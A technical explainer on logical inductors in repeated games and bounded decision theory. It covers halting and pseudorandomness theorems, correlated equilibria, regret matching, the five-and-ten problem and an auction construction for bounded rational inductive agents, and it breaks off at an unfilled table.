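A program may also run forever and never move. Three theorems about halting, which again cover any computation, address this. Take a polynomial-time list of programs, each with an input:

- If they all halt, A's price for "program n halts on its input" approaches 1 on day n. The programs may take any length of time to finish.
- If the axioms prove that none of them halts, the price approaches 0.
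- If none of them halts but the axioms can't prove it, A's price for "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for every computable function f, however fast it grows.

The second theorem covers the two programs in matching pennies that try to simulate each other. If B finished, the copy of A that it simulates would have finished in fewer steps, and the copy of B inside that one in fewer still. There would then be no shortest run, so neither program ever finishes. Arithmetic can prove this, so a logical inductor that meets an endless series of such pairs learns without simulating them that they will never answer.

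The third theorem is useful to an agent with a deadline. A can't become certain that B will run forever if the axioms don't settle the question, but it learns not to expect a move from B within any time limit that a program can compute.

### When B's moves look random

Even if no efficient method predicts B's individual moves, A can still learn how often B plays heads. The theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies defines this kind of unpredictability using weightings. A weighting gives each day a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers must add up to infinity. A polynomial-time program must output the formula for each day's number, which may depend continuously on A's prices so far. B's moves are pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of heads approaches p under every such weighting. This means that no efficient way of picking out days finds a set on which heads has a long-run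 frequency other than p.

If B's moves are pseudorandom with frequency 0.7, the theorem guarantees that a<sub>n</sub> approaches 0.7. If the price kept dropping to 0.6, a trader could buy on those days and make an average profit of 10 cents per share, since about 70% of the shares would pay out. The theorem covers any computation, but its conditions exclude some agents that look random in practice.

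For example, suppose B uses an ordinary pseudorandom number generator with a fixed seed. B then runs in polynomial time, and one of the traders on the list uses the same generator and seed. That trader can compute every move in advance, so a<sub>n</sub> approaches the truth about each move instead of 0.7. To stay unpredictable forever, B needs a source that no polynomial-time program can reproduce. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient program can find the digits.

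A physical coin would also defeat every trader, but the theorem doesn't cover it because each h<sub>n</sub> has to be something the axioms can prove or disprove, and they can't do this for a coin toss. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could feed the market a random bit each day, but they don't include that construction in the paper.

B's frequency of heads may change over time. If B plays heads 70% of the time on even days and 40% on odd days, and its moves are otherwise unpredictable, a more general version of the theorem implies that prices approach 0.7 on even days and 0.4 on odd days.

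### When A finds out what B did

Many agents are neither predictable nor random in this sense. For them the main result is recurring unbiasedness, which requires only that the axioms settle each h<sub>n</sub> eventually. Let t<sub>i</sub> be 1 if B plays heads on day i and 0 otherwise. For any weighting w of the kind just described, consider A's average error up to day n:

[w<sub>1</sub>(a<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) + … + w<sub>n</sub>(a<sub>n</sub> − t<sub>n</sub>)] / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>).

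This average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Calibration follows from the weighting that selects the days when A's price is near 0.8. If the share of heads on those days converges, it converges to a value near 0.8.

The theorem allows the average to move away from 0 between its returns. Suppose B plays in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 days and so on, and a remote digit of π sets the side B plays throughout each block. Nobody can compute a block's digit before the block ends. A's best price is therefore 0.5 throughout, and a version of the frequency theorem shows that A's price approaches 0.5. If the first three blocks are tails, the fourth heads and the fifth tails, the record looks like this.

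| Day | Days of heads so far | Share of heads | A's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 1,111 | 1,000 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11,111 | 1,000 | 0.09 | +0.41 |

A's average error is 0 on day 2,000 but large on most days before and after. It returns to 0 whenever the blocks switch sides for long enough, which satisfies the theorem.

A would do much better if it learned each move before having to predict the next, because B's first move in a block reveals the rest. The theorem for this situation, unbiasedness from feedback, applies only to a subsequence of days spaced far enough apart that a program can work out what B did on one of them by the time the next arrives. On such a subsequence, A's average error converges to 0.

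The days the theorem covers can be very far apart. Suppose computing B's move for day n takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Starting from day 2, the theorem then covers days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, followed by a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits. Between those days, a cautious trader still has its money in an earlier, unsettled bet, so it can't exploit A's new mistakes.

Traders get this kind of feedback by computing B's moves. A trader's orders depend only on the date and A's prices, so a trader that needs yesterday's move has to work it out. Reports of B's moves could reach A through the deductive process, but that process is a program. If a trader could run it fast enough to read yesterday's move, it could also run it one day further and read today's. B would then be predictable in the sense of provability induction. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that learns about B by observing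 it, for example through a camera.

Another result applies when A doesn't know the opponent's code. Let b<sub>n</sub> stand for "the opponent plays heads on day n", and let the axioms leave every b<sub>n</sub> open. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that A's limiting prices, which it would reach after unlimited thought, give any finite record of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. Conditional on past moves, the limiting prices would therefore come to predict any opponent that follows a program. But no program can compute the limiting prices, so A doesn't have them on any day.

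The outcome never becomes known if B runs forever and the axioms can't prove that it does. A's price for h<sub>n</sub> then settles strictly between 0 and 1, and the guarantees about average error no longer apply because the price can never be checked against the outcome.

### What A knows about its own prices

The theorems on introspection and self-trust cover only the inductor's own beliefs. Introspection guarantees that A comes to know its current prices. For example, if A's price for h<sub>n</sub> is 0.65, A will eventually be almost certain of the sentence "my price for h<sub>n</sub> today is between 0.6 and 0.7". If the price is 0.8, A will eventually be almost certain that this sentence is false. The guarantee excludes prices very close to 0.6 or 0.7, but the excluded margin shrinks to 0 over time.

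A can do this even though its own algorithm is far too slow for any trader to run. The traders receive A's prices as inputs, so they don't have to compute them, but they don't receive B's prices.

To A, a sentence about B's prices is an ordinary sentence. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues contrast their approach with models of belief in epistemic logic, which add special symbols for "knows" and "believes". In logical induction, a belief is a program's output, so "B's price for φ is above 0.7" is the same kind of claim as "this program outputs 3". A can assign that claim a price, but introspection doesn't make the price accurate.

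Self-trust concerns A's future beliefs. Roughly,

E<sub>now</sub>(φ | P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If A learned that next month it would give heads more than 95%, it would give heads at least about 95% now. This property is called self-trust. Its exact version replaces a sharp threshold such as "more than 95%" with a gradual one, because of sentences such as "my price for this sentence next month will be below 0.5". If A learned that the later price would be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that the sentence is false, and so shouldn't defer to its later price. A related theorem rules out predictable changes of mind, because A's price today approaches the price it expects to have later.

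Replacing P<sub>later</sub> with B's price would turn this into a claim that A trusts B. The theorem doesn't support that claim, which would need a separate argument. A trader can profit from a predictable gap between A's price today and A's price next month by buying at one and selling at the other. But it can't buy from A and sell to B, because B's prices belong to a different market.

### When B plays against A's price

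Suppose B waits for A's price and then plays heads exactly when a<sub>n</sub> is below 0.5. Then h<sub>n</sub> has the same form as the self-referential sentence χ. Paradox resistance, the general theorem about such sentences, implies that A's price for h<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches a fixed p if the axioms prove, for every n, that h<sub>n</sub> is true if and only if that price is below p. Here p is 0.5.

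The theorem concerns the inductor's beliefs about its own prices, and it applies to B only because B bases its move on one of those prices. B must follow the rule exactly, on the same day and for the same sentence. It must also know a<sub>n</sub> precisely, so either A publishes the price or B has enough computing time to run A's whole algorithm and compare the result with 0.5.

By recurring unbiasedness, the share of days on which B plays heads keeps returning to about one half, so a price near 0.5 is reasonable on average. But that price doesn't help A predict B's move on any given day. Only B knows that move, because B sees the exact price. The effect on the players' winnings depends on how A turns its prices into moves, which is a question for the theory of repeated games.

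The theorem no longer applies if B's rule changes slightly. If B reacts to yesterday's price instead of today's, A's traders can see the number B is using. For example, if yesterday's price was 0.1, B will play heads, and A's price for heads will be close to 1 once the traders have learned the rule. If B instead plays heads when today's price is above 0.5, a price of either 0 or 1 would turn out to be correct, and paradox resistance gives no reason to expect one over the other.

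### When B is a logical inductor too

Suppose B also forms its beliefs with a logical inductor and plays heads when its own price for some sentence is above 0.5. B is then slower than all of A's traders, because no logical inductor over these axioms can run in polynomial time. If one could, a trader could compute its price for "this sentence's price today is below 0.5" in advance, buy or sell accordingly, and be right every time. The trader's order would meet the continuity requirement because it would be fixed, whatever the price.

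A's traders therefore can't predict B by running it. Provability induction still applies if B's moves follow a simple pattern, and the frequency theorem applies if they look random with a stable frequency, but the definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee either condition. Recurring unbiasedness applies because B's program finishes every day and the axioms can prove what it outputs. So A's average error keeps returning to 0, and it converges to 0 on days spaced widely enough for A's traders to compute B's move on one before the next.

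Zero average error is a low standard for prediction. If B plays heads on half the days and A's price is always 0.5, the average error is 0 even though A is off by 0.5 every day.

A's beliefs about B's prices and moves will at least become consistent with each other, even though A can't compute either. B plays heads exactly when its price for the chosen sentence is above 0.5, so A's prices for "B plays heads" and "B's price is above 0.5" converge to each other.

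Giving A more computing power changes the result. Garrabrant and colleagues limited traders to polynomial time partly for convenience, and a looser limit would produce a stronger but slower inductor. If A's traders had enough time to run B, A should learn to predict B's moves as it does those of any simple program. But A and B can't both have this advantage, because an inductor always takes longer to run than its own traders are allowed, by the argument about "my price today is below 0.5". If A's traders have time to compute B's prices, B's traders don't have time to compute A's. Two programs face the same obstacle when they try to simulate each other within a thousand steps.

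### Why none of this covers a single encounter

All these guarantees apply only in the long run. An inductor can satisfy the criterion despite any finite number of nonsense prices, so a<sub>23</sub> could be 0 even if B is a one-line program that always plays heads.

For the standard algorithm, the earlier bound on a trader's winnings does at least limit how many mistakes A makes. Suppose the tenth trader on TradingFirm's list buys one share whenever the price of a listed theorem is below 90 cents, then waits for the proof. With a budget of $1, it can never be more than 3 · 2<sup>11</sup> = $6,144 ahead. It earns at least 10 cents a share, so it can complete at most 61,440 purchases. The bound doubles with each further place on the list, and a program of realistic length would be much further down. The bound also doesn't show on which days the mistakes occur.

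No general rule can supply those dates. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can take a sentence φ and a tolerance ε and return a day after which the price of φ, if φ is provable, stays above 1 − ε. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible. One would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for an ε and a day after the program's date on which A's price for φ is at most 1 − ε. The first search succeeds if φ is provable, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because the price then settles below 1.

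A can benefit from the theorems even if it faces a new program B<sub>n</sub> each day, because the sentences in a sequence can be about different programs. A can learn from the whole series if a polynomial-time program can write out the source code of each opponent. For example, if every opponent plays heads, A's price for "B<sub>n</sub> plays heads" approaches 1.

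## What happens when logical inductors play repeated games?

A logical inductor only makes predictions, so it needs a rule for turning them into moves to play a game. The simplest rule is to choose the move with the highest expected payoff according to its current predictions. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that players who follow this rule in a repeated game converge to correlated equilibria, provided that no player's own move gives it information about the others' moves.

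Garrabrant and colleagues had hoped for results of this kind. In slides on logical induction, Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's four coauthors, listed Nash and correlated equilibria among the tools that assume logically omniscient agents and still needed versions for bounded agents.

### Turning prices into moves

A finite set of players plays the same game every day. Each player has finitely many moves and its own logical inductor, which assigns a price to every joint outcome, meaning a combination of all the players' moves. If player A has one opponent, B, these prices form a table with a row for each of A's moves and a column for each of B's. With more players, each column stands for a combination of everyone else's moves, so the proof can treat any game as A against the rest.

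The post's main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. The payoffs below are illustrative, with driver A's listed first.

| | B goes straight | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| A swerves | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A's expected payoff for a move is the average over B's possible moves, given that A makes that move:

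E(a) = Σ<sub>b</sub> P(a, b)·u(a, b) / Σ<sub>b</sub> P(a, b),

where P(a, b) is A's price for the joint outcome and u(a, b) is A's payoff. Suppose A's prices are 0.01 for a crash, 0.19 for "A straight, B swerves", 0.04 for "A swerves, B straight" and 0.76 for both swerving. Going straight then has an expected payoff of (−0.10 + 0.19)/0.20 = 0.45, and swerving has −0.04/0.80 = −0.05, so A goes straight. In general, if A expects B to go straight with probability q whatever A does, going straight pays 1 − 11q and swerving pays −q. Going straight is better when q is below 0.1, and swerving is better when q is above it.

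The formula breaks down if A's price for making a move is 0. Also, an inductor that wrongly expects a move to end badly will avoid it and never find out that it was wrong. Each player therefore explores, occasionally making a move regardless of the expected payoff. Exploration must never stop, but it must take up a share of the days that shrinks toward 0. For example, a player that explores on day n with probability 1/n would do so about 14 times in the first million days. The proof also needs exploration to continue forever within any infinite set of days that a fast program can pick out.

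### From calibration to equilibrium

The argument adapts a theorem from *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997). Foster and Vohra proved that if two players make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves and play a best response to those forecasts, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

In a correlated equilibrium, each move A makes must be a best response to the frequencies of B's moves on the days A made that move. The proof first sorts the days by their prices. For example, 1,000 days of Chicken might fall into four groups.

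| A's price for "B goes straight" | Days | A's move | Days on which B went straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 300 | straight | 6 |
| 0.05 | 200 | straight | 10 |
| 0.40 | 400 | swerve | 160 |
| 0.90 | 100 | swerve | 90 |

The last column follows from calibration, because B goes straight on about 2% of the days when the price is 0.02, and likewise for the other prices. A went straight on 500 days, and B did the same on 16 of them, or 3.2%. That is below 10%, so going straight was a best response to what B did on those days. A swerved on the other 500 days, and B went straight on 250 of them, or 50%, so swerving was a best response on those days.

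This had to happen, because an average of numbers below 0.1 is itself below 0.1. With more moves, the corresponding fact is that the set of beliefs to which a given move is a best response is convex. If a move does at least as well as every alternative under two different beliefs about B, it also does so under any mixture of them, because expected payoffs are averages. For a move a, the frequencies of the others' moves on the days when A plays a approach

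q = Σ<sub>C</sub> N<sub>C</sub>·m<sub>C</sub>·q<sub>C</sub> / Σ<sub>C</sub> N<sub>C</sub>·m<sub>C</sub>,

where C runs over the groups of days in which a is a best response, N<sub>C</sub> is the number of days in the group, m<sub>C</sub> is the probability that A gives to playing a on those days, and q<sub>C</sub> is A's belief about the others. This is a weighted average of beliefs to which a is a best response, so a is a best response to q as well.

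The same reasoning applies to B, whose prices sort the days differently. In this example, A goes straight on 16 of the 266 days when B goes straight (6%) and on 484 of the 734 days when B swerves (66%). Neither player would have gained by switching every instance of one move to the other, so the record is a correlated equilibrium.

The formula leaves out groups in which a is not a best response. The post relies on a lemma showing that A plays a on a vanishing share of days in such groups. Exploration gives A's inductor enough evidence to learn that another move has a higher payoff, and A then chooses that move.

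For logical inductors, the post also sorts days into overlapping groups, because traders can depend on prices only continuously and so can't pick out exactly the days on which a price was between 0.395 and 0.405. Each day belongs to several groups in proportions that add up to 1. For example, a day with a price of 0.405 might count half towards the group around 0.40 and half towards the group around 0.41. Two extra groups collect the early days on which the prices of all the outcomes add up to noticeably more or less than 1. Narrower groups bring the result as close as desired to the exact one.

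By the theorem, the overall frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, but they could drift from one equilibrium to another forever.

One step in the post assumes that the frequencies within each group come to match the prices, but logical induction isn't known to ensure this. The calibration theorem guarantees it only if those frequencies converge, and they didn't for the agent that switched sides in ever longer blocks.

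Learning in games can produce such blocks. In fictitious play, a learning rule, each player best responds to the overall frequencies of the opponent's past moves. Foster and Vohra discuss Lloyd Shapley's three-move game, in which two such players cycle through six outcomes, stay longer at each one with every cycle, and never come close to a correlated equilibrium. A logical inductor is a far better forecaster than this, but the post's argument doesn't rule out a similar cycle between two inductors.

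### When a player's move reveals the opponent's

A's formula values a move by what A expects B to do *given that move*. The definition of a correlated equilibrium instead compares A's payoff with what A would get by changing its move while B's stayed the same. Decision theorists call the first way of evaluating a move evidential and the second causal. The two agree if A learns nothing about B's move from its own, as in the first example, where A's prices gave B a 0.05 probability of going straight whichever move A made. The post has to assume that this holds for every player's prices in the limit, and calls the assumption "no subjective dependencies".

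The assumption fails when one player can predict another. The post describes a variant of matching pennies in which A wants the coins to differ and B wants them to match. A gets 1 if they differ, nothing if both show tails, and a small amount, say 0.02, if both show heads. B is a much stronger inductor that can work out which move A's prices favour. B can foresee everything except when A will explore.

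Suppose A plays tails only when exploring. Each tails surprises B and pays A 1, so A learns to expect a high payoff from tails and starts choosing it deliberately. B foresees these deliberate choices and plays tails too, so A gets 0 from them. A's expected payoff for tails falls until it equals the 0.02 available from heads. At that point, about one in 50 of A's tails is exploratory, and B anticipates the other 49.

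Exploration takes up a vanishing share of the days, so A also plays tails on a vanishing share, even though it does so 50 times as often as exploration produces tails. If exploration produces seven tails in a million days, A plays tails on only about 350 days. On nearly all the remaining days, both players show heads and A collects 0.02. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where both players randomise at close to even odds, A would average about 0.505.

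The outcome is not a correlated equilibrium either. If B's choice of heads stayed fixed, A could switch to tails and get 1. A's inductor has correctly learned that switching doesn't work, because when A deliberately chooses tails, B has nearly always chosen tails too. A's prices are accurate, but A does badly because B can predict its choices. A player with a private coin whose flips B couldn't predict would average at least 0.5 by flipping it to choose between heads and tails.

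According to the post, the assumption holds if the players have roughly equal computing power, because they are then all bad enough at predicting each other. The post doesn't prove this. A commenter asked whether the assumption had been proved in any non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players, and received no reply.

The assumption appears to be false, at least for identical copies. Two copies of the same program with the same inputs are equally strong and neither can run the other in time, but they always make the same move. In Chicken, each copy's inductor should learn that going straight leads to a crash, with a payoff of −10, and that swerving means both swerve, with a payoff of 0. Both copies then swerve every day. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because either copy would get 1 by going straight if the other still swerved. Equal strength therefore isn't enough for the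 assumption to hold, because it also matters whether the players' reasoning is related. The assumption could fail for agents that share code or training, even if none of them can simulate another.

### Taking turns in Chicken

According to the post, inductors probably don't always converge to Nash equilibria, which are a special case of correlated equilibria. If they did, saying that they converge to correlated equilibria would be true but would understate the result. The post gives two reasons for doubt. In some games, the only Nash equilibrium is unstable, and small departures from it give the players reasons to move further away. In Chicken, the players could learn to take turns.

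Suppose A goes straight and B swerves on even days, and they swap roles on odd days. Each player's payoff alternates between 1 and −1, averaging 0. When B swerves, A would do worse by swerving too. When B goes straight, A gets −1 by swerving and would get −10 by going straight. The alternation is a correlated equilibrium in which the date coordinates the players, as a traffic light would.

None of the three Nash equilibria of the one-day game matches this record. In two of them, the same player goes straight every day and the other always swerves. In the third, each player independently goes straight with probability 0.1, so both average −0.1 a day and crash on one day in 100.

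The post describes how two inductors might come to take turns going straight. A's inductor happens to contain a trader with a very large starting budget that holds down the expected payoff of swerving on even days, so A goes straight on those days. B's inductor contains a similar trader for odd days. A fast program can list the even days, so B learns that A is very likely to go straight on them and swerves, and A learns the same about B on odd days. The two traders eventually run out of money, but by then the pattern continues without them. If A explores by going straight on an odd day, it crashes into B, which confirms that A should swerve on odd days.

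The post describes this account as a sketch, and it depends on a convenient choice of traders. If A's rich trader were active every day and B had none, A would go straight every day and get 1, while B would swerve and get −1. If both inductors had a rich trader for the same days, they would crash until one of the traders ran out of money. The logical induction criterion allows all of these outcomes, since a trader with a finite budget can distort prices only for a limited time. The equilibrium the players reach can therefore depend on arbitrary features of their inductors, and one player can get 1 a day forever while the other gets −1.

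### Simpler ways to reach a correlated equilibrium

A player doesn't need a logical inductor to satisfy the conditions of Foster and Vohra's theorem. Their players forecast only the opponent's moves, without conditioning on their own, so the theorem doesn't require the post's independence assumption. The theorem does require calibrated forecasts, and no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every opponent, because an opponent that knows the forecast can choose moves that make it wrong. Foster and Vohra's forecaster randomises, which lets it stay calibrated whatever the opponent does. The most demanding calculation in their method is inverting a matrix.

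They also proved a near-converse, that in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium has calibrated forecasts that lead the players to it. Calibration alone therefore can't guarantee a Nash equilibrium or favour one correlated equilibrium over another.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes a procedure called regret matching, which uses no forecasts. For each alternative to its last move, a player calculates how much more it would have earned by playing the alternative every time it played that move. The player then switches to each alternative with a probability proportional to this regret, or zero if the alternative would have done no better. If it doesn't switch, it repeats its last move.

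For example, suppose A has played 100 rounds of Chicken and swerved in 60 of them, and B went straight in 3 of those 60. Swerving earned A a total of −3. Going straight in the same rounds would have earned 3 × (−10) + 57 × 1 = 27. The difference is 30, or 0.3 per round when averaged over all 100 rounds. The procedure divides this average by a constant to get the probability of switching. The constant must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating its last move. If the constant is 30 and A has just swerved, A goes straight in the next round with probability 1%.

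Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone plays like this, the record of play converges with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria. Each player has to know its own payoffs and see the others' moves, but it doesn't need to know the others' payoffs. In a modified version, a player doesn't need to know the game or see anyone else's moves, because it can estimate its regrets from its own past payoffs.

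The proof relies on the fact that the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if every player's average regret shrinks to zero for every replacement of the form "whenever I did this, I should have done that". In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain on average from such a replacement.

Hart and Mas-Colell give two reasons why Nash equilibria are harder to reach. All players see the same history, which acts as a coordinating signal, so their moves are unlikely to be independent. The set of Nash equilibria is also much more complicated than the set of correlated equilibria, which has a simple convex shape.

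Players can still get close to Nash equilibrium if they share their forecasts. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster study a public forecast of everyone's moves that is calibrated only under tests that depend continuously on the forecast. This restriction resembles the one on traders in logical induction, and it allows a deterministic forecaster to succeed. Each player privately rounds the forecast at random, for example turning 0.8606 into 0.87 with probability 0.06 and into 0.86 otherwise, and then plays a best response. Because the rounding is private, the players' moves on any day are independent given the forecast. An accurate forecast must then predict independent moves, each close to a best response to the others. Kakade and Foster prove that the record of play converges to a mixture of Nash equilibria.

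Alternation in Chicken passes this stricter test because it is an equal mixture of two Nash equilibria. A signal that gives equal chances to "only A swerves", "only B swerves" and "both swerve" produces a correlated equilibrium that fails the test. It fails because the only Nash equilibrium in which both players ever swerve also includes crashes, and this signal never produces a crash. The post's players each have a private inductor instead of a public forecast, so Kakade and Foster's theorem doesn't apply to them.

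### Does logical induction add anything here?

Logical induction is a worse route to correlated equilibrium than regret matching, because it needs an independence assumption that nobody has proved for an interesting case and its guarantees don't limit how long learning takes. Hart and Mas-Colell show that, for a procedure closely related to regret matching, average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so playing 100 times as many rounds reduces it to about a tenth. This procedure works however the other players choose their moves, as long as they can't predict the player's random draws.

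The difference in how much each player must track grows with the number of players. In a game with 30 players and two moves each, the post's method requires every inductor to price more than a billion joint outcomes, while a player using regret matching keeps two running averages however many other players there are. The simplicity of regret matching also weakens the case for the post as a step beyond omniscient game theory, because earlier work had already shown that very limited players can reach correlated equilibria.

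A logical inductor can detect patterns that a calibrated forecaster may miss. Foster and Vohra give an example in which two players of matching pennies both forecast a 50% chance of heads every day. This leaves each player indifferent between heads and tails, and both happen to break the tie by playing heads on even days and tails on odd days. Their forecasts are calibrated because each player shows heads half the time, but the coins match every day and the same player always wins. Foster and Vohra exclude this case by requiring players to break ties in the same way each time. A logical inductor wouldn't stay at 50%, because a trader that bought "heads" on even days and sold it on odd days would exploit that price.

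The same argument limits how two inductors can play matching pennies. Setting exploration aside, suppose a fast program could list A's moves. B would learn them and play the winning response almost every day. But then a fast program could list B's moves too, and A would learn those and stop losing. A can't both lose almost every day and stop losing, so neither player's moves can follow a pattern that a fast program computes. Foster and Vohra's theorem permits such patterns as long as the overall record of play approaches an equilibrium.

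An inductor can also learn from an opponent's source code and apply what it learns to a new opponent, while the basic form of regret matching learns only from past rounds of the same game. This would matter most to agents that rarely face the same situation twice, such as a program that negotiates a different contract with a different counterpart each day. The post's theorem doesn't cover such agents, because it concerns how often each outcome occurs in one game that the same players repeat forever.

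## How should a bounded agent choose when others predict it?

Proofs gradually correct a logical inductor's beliefs about mathematics. But an agent that uses those beliefs to choose between options sees only the result of the option it takes, so its beliefs about the other options can stay wrong forever.

### The five-and-ten problem

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can take either 5 or 10. Its reward is the number it takes divided by 10, so taking 10 is obviously better. The agent compares what its inductor expects from each action:

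```
if E(reward | I take 5) > E(reward | I take 10):  take 5
otherwise:                                        take 10
```

With some logical inductors, this agent settles on taking 5, although one would expect it to learn to take 10. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the inner market and bets through conditional contracts, which lapse if their condition is false. Its bets hold the expected reward for taking 5 near 0.5 and the expected reward for taking 10 near 0. The agent therefore takes 5 and gets 0.5. The bets about taking 5 are accurate, and the bets about taking 10 lapse. The trader loses nothing, so it can place the same bets the next day.

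Conditional contracts are combinations of ordinary shares. To bet against a reward of 1, given that the agent takes 10, a trader can sell one share in "I take 10 and my reward is 1" and buy 0.05 shares in "I take 10". When the conditional probability is 5%, the sale exactly covers the cost of the purchase. If the agent then takes 5, both shares are worthless and nobody gains or loses. A trader that correctly expects 10 to pay 1 can't profit from the mistaken 5%, because its shares are worthless too. The prices therefore satisfy the logical induction criterion.

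In the standard algorithm, a trader's starting money depends on its place in TradingFirm's list, and the list can be in any order, so an arbitrary ordering can make the agent choose the worse option forever. A rich trader that bets wrongly on a digit of π eventually loses its money, but a rich trader whose bets keep the agent on the worse option never does, because those bets prevent the test that would refute them.

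A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested adding traders that keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that the agent has to actually take the action sometimes, because the contracts will still lapse if it only expects to. He also pointed out an easier fix for this example, which is to use an inductor that gives proven statements a probability of 1 and keeps its beliefs consistent. It would correctly predict that taking 10 yields 1. But an agent often can't prove in time what its actions lead to, especially when the result depends on another agent.

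### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is exploration, as in the repeated games. Garrabrant's version of the agent takes an action whenever its inductor gives that action a probability below some small ε, and otherwise compares expectations as before. When the agent takes 10, the rich trader's bets about that action are settled and the trader loses money. The agent learns to take 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

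An obvious problem with exploration is that one of the actions might be disastrous. With ε at 1%, an agent that makes a million decisions takes the bad action about 10,000 times. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that others may foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its exploratory ones, as in the variant of matching pennies with a stronger opponent.

Suppose the reward, apart from scaling, is the number the agent takes plus 100 times the probability its inductor gives to "I take 5". This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in which a predictor rewards an agent for being the kind that turns down a small extra gain. The predictor here has only the information available to the agent's own inductor, so it can't predict when the agent will explore. If the agent nearly always takes 5 and the probability is 0.99, taking 5 gives a reward of 5 + 99 = 104, while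 an exploratory 10 gives 10 + 99 = 109. The agent learns that 10 gives a higher reward and switches to it. The probability of 5 then falls to about 0.01, and the agent gets about 11 a day instead of 104.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, both get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an exploring agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, and both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the exploratory defections, so each one gives the agent 1 instead of 0.6. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict this, and both end up with 0.2.

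### Making hypotheses promise a reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead of beliefs. In each round, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options, and picks one for a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not pick, so it does not need to specify what would have happened otherwise. Later problems may depend on earlier choices, but the agent is myopic, meaning it tries to maximise only the current round's reward.

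One of their examples shows why they avoid omniscient reasoning here. Option a<sub>0</sub> pays 0.5 for certain. Option a<sub>1</sub> pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a<sub>0</sub> on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would face the same contradiction as two perfect predictors in matching pennies, because whichever option it was about to choose, the other would be worth more.

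The agent in the theory outputs a choice and an estimate of its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts the reward for choosing it. An agent is a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two requirements.

It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. Write e<sub>t</sub> for its estimate in round t and r<sub>t</sub> for its reward. For every ε > 0, the average

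[(e<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>) + … + (e<sub>T</sub> − r<sub>T</sub>)] / T

must stay below ε from some round on. This is easy to satisfy alone, since an agent could choose badly and always estimate 0.

The other requirement, called coverage, rules this out. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens in only finitely many rounds, the agent owes the hypothesis nothing. If it happens infinitely often, the agent needs evidence for turning the hypothesis down. It must have a set M of test rounds in which it chose what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record up to round T is

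the sum of (r<sub>t</sub> − h<sub>t</sub>) over the rounds t in M up to T,

where h<sub>t</sub> is the promised reward. Over the rounds in which the hypothesis outpromises the agent, this record must fall to minus infinity. The agent may therefore keep ignoring high promises only if its tests keep showing that the hypothesis breaks them.

Together, the requirements solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose a hypothesis recommends 10 and promises 1. The promise holds in every test, so the hypothesis's record never falls below 0. The agent can't turn it down infinitely often, so the agent's estimate must eventually be 1 in every round. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn 1 on average, which requires taking 10 in nearly every round. The trader that blocked this in the inductor has no counterpart here, because a hypothesis can only promise a reward for its own recommendation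 and can't bet that another option would turn out badly.

The promises are necessary because rewards alone can mislead. Suppose an agent follows whichever policy has earned more in its tests. One policy always takes the largest number on offer, and another takes the smallest number above one half, if there is one. The agent tests the first policy when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and earns 0.4. It tests the second when the options are 0.6 and 0.9, and earns 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. If the first policy comes with promises, the promises are 0.4 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. The agent can then judge the policy by whether it earns what was promised, regardless of which rounds it is tested in.

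### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the agent gets. Each round, every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(t·i²) for hypothesis i in round t.

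Suppose option S always pays 0.5 and option R always pays 0.2. The first hypothesis recommends S and promises 0.5. The second recommends R and promises 0.9. To shorten the example, both start with 1 unit of money. The second hypothesis's allowance in round t is 1/(4t).

| Round | Second hypothesis's money | Its bid | Option taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
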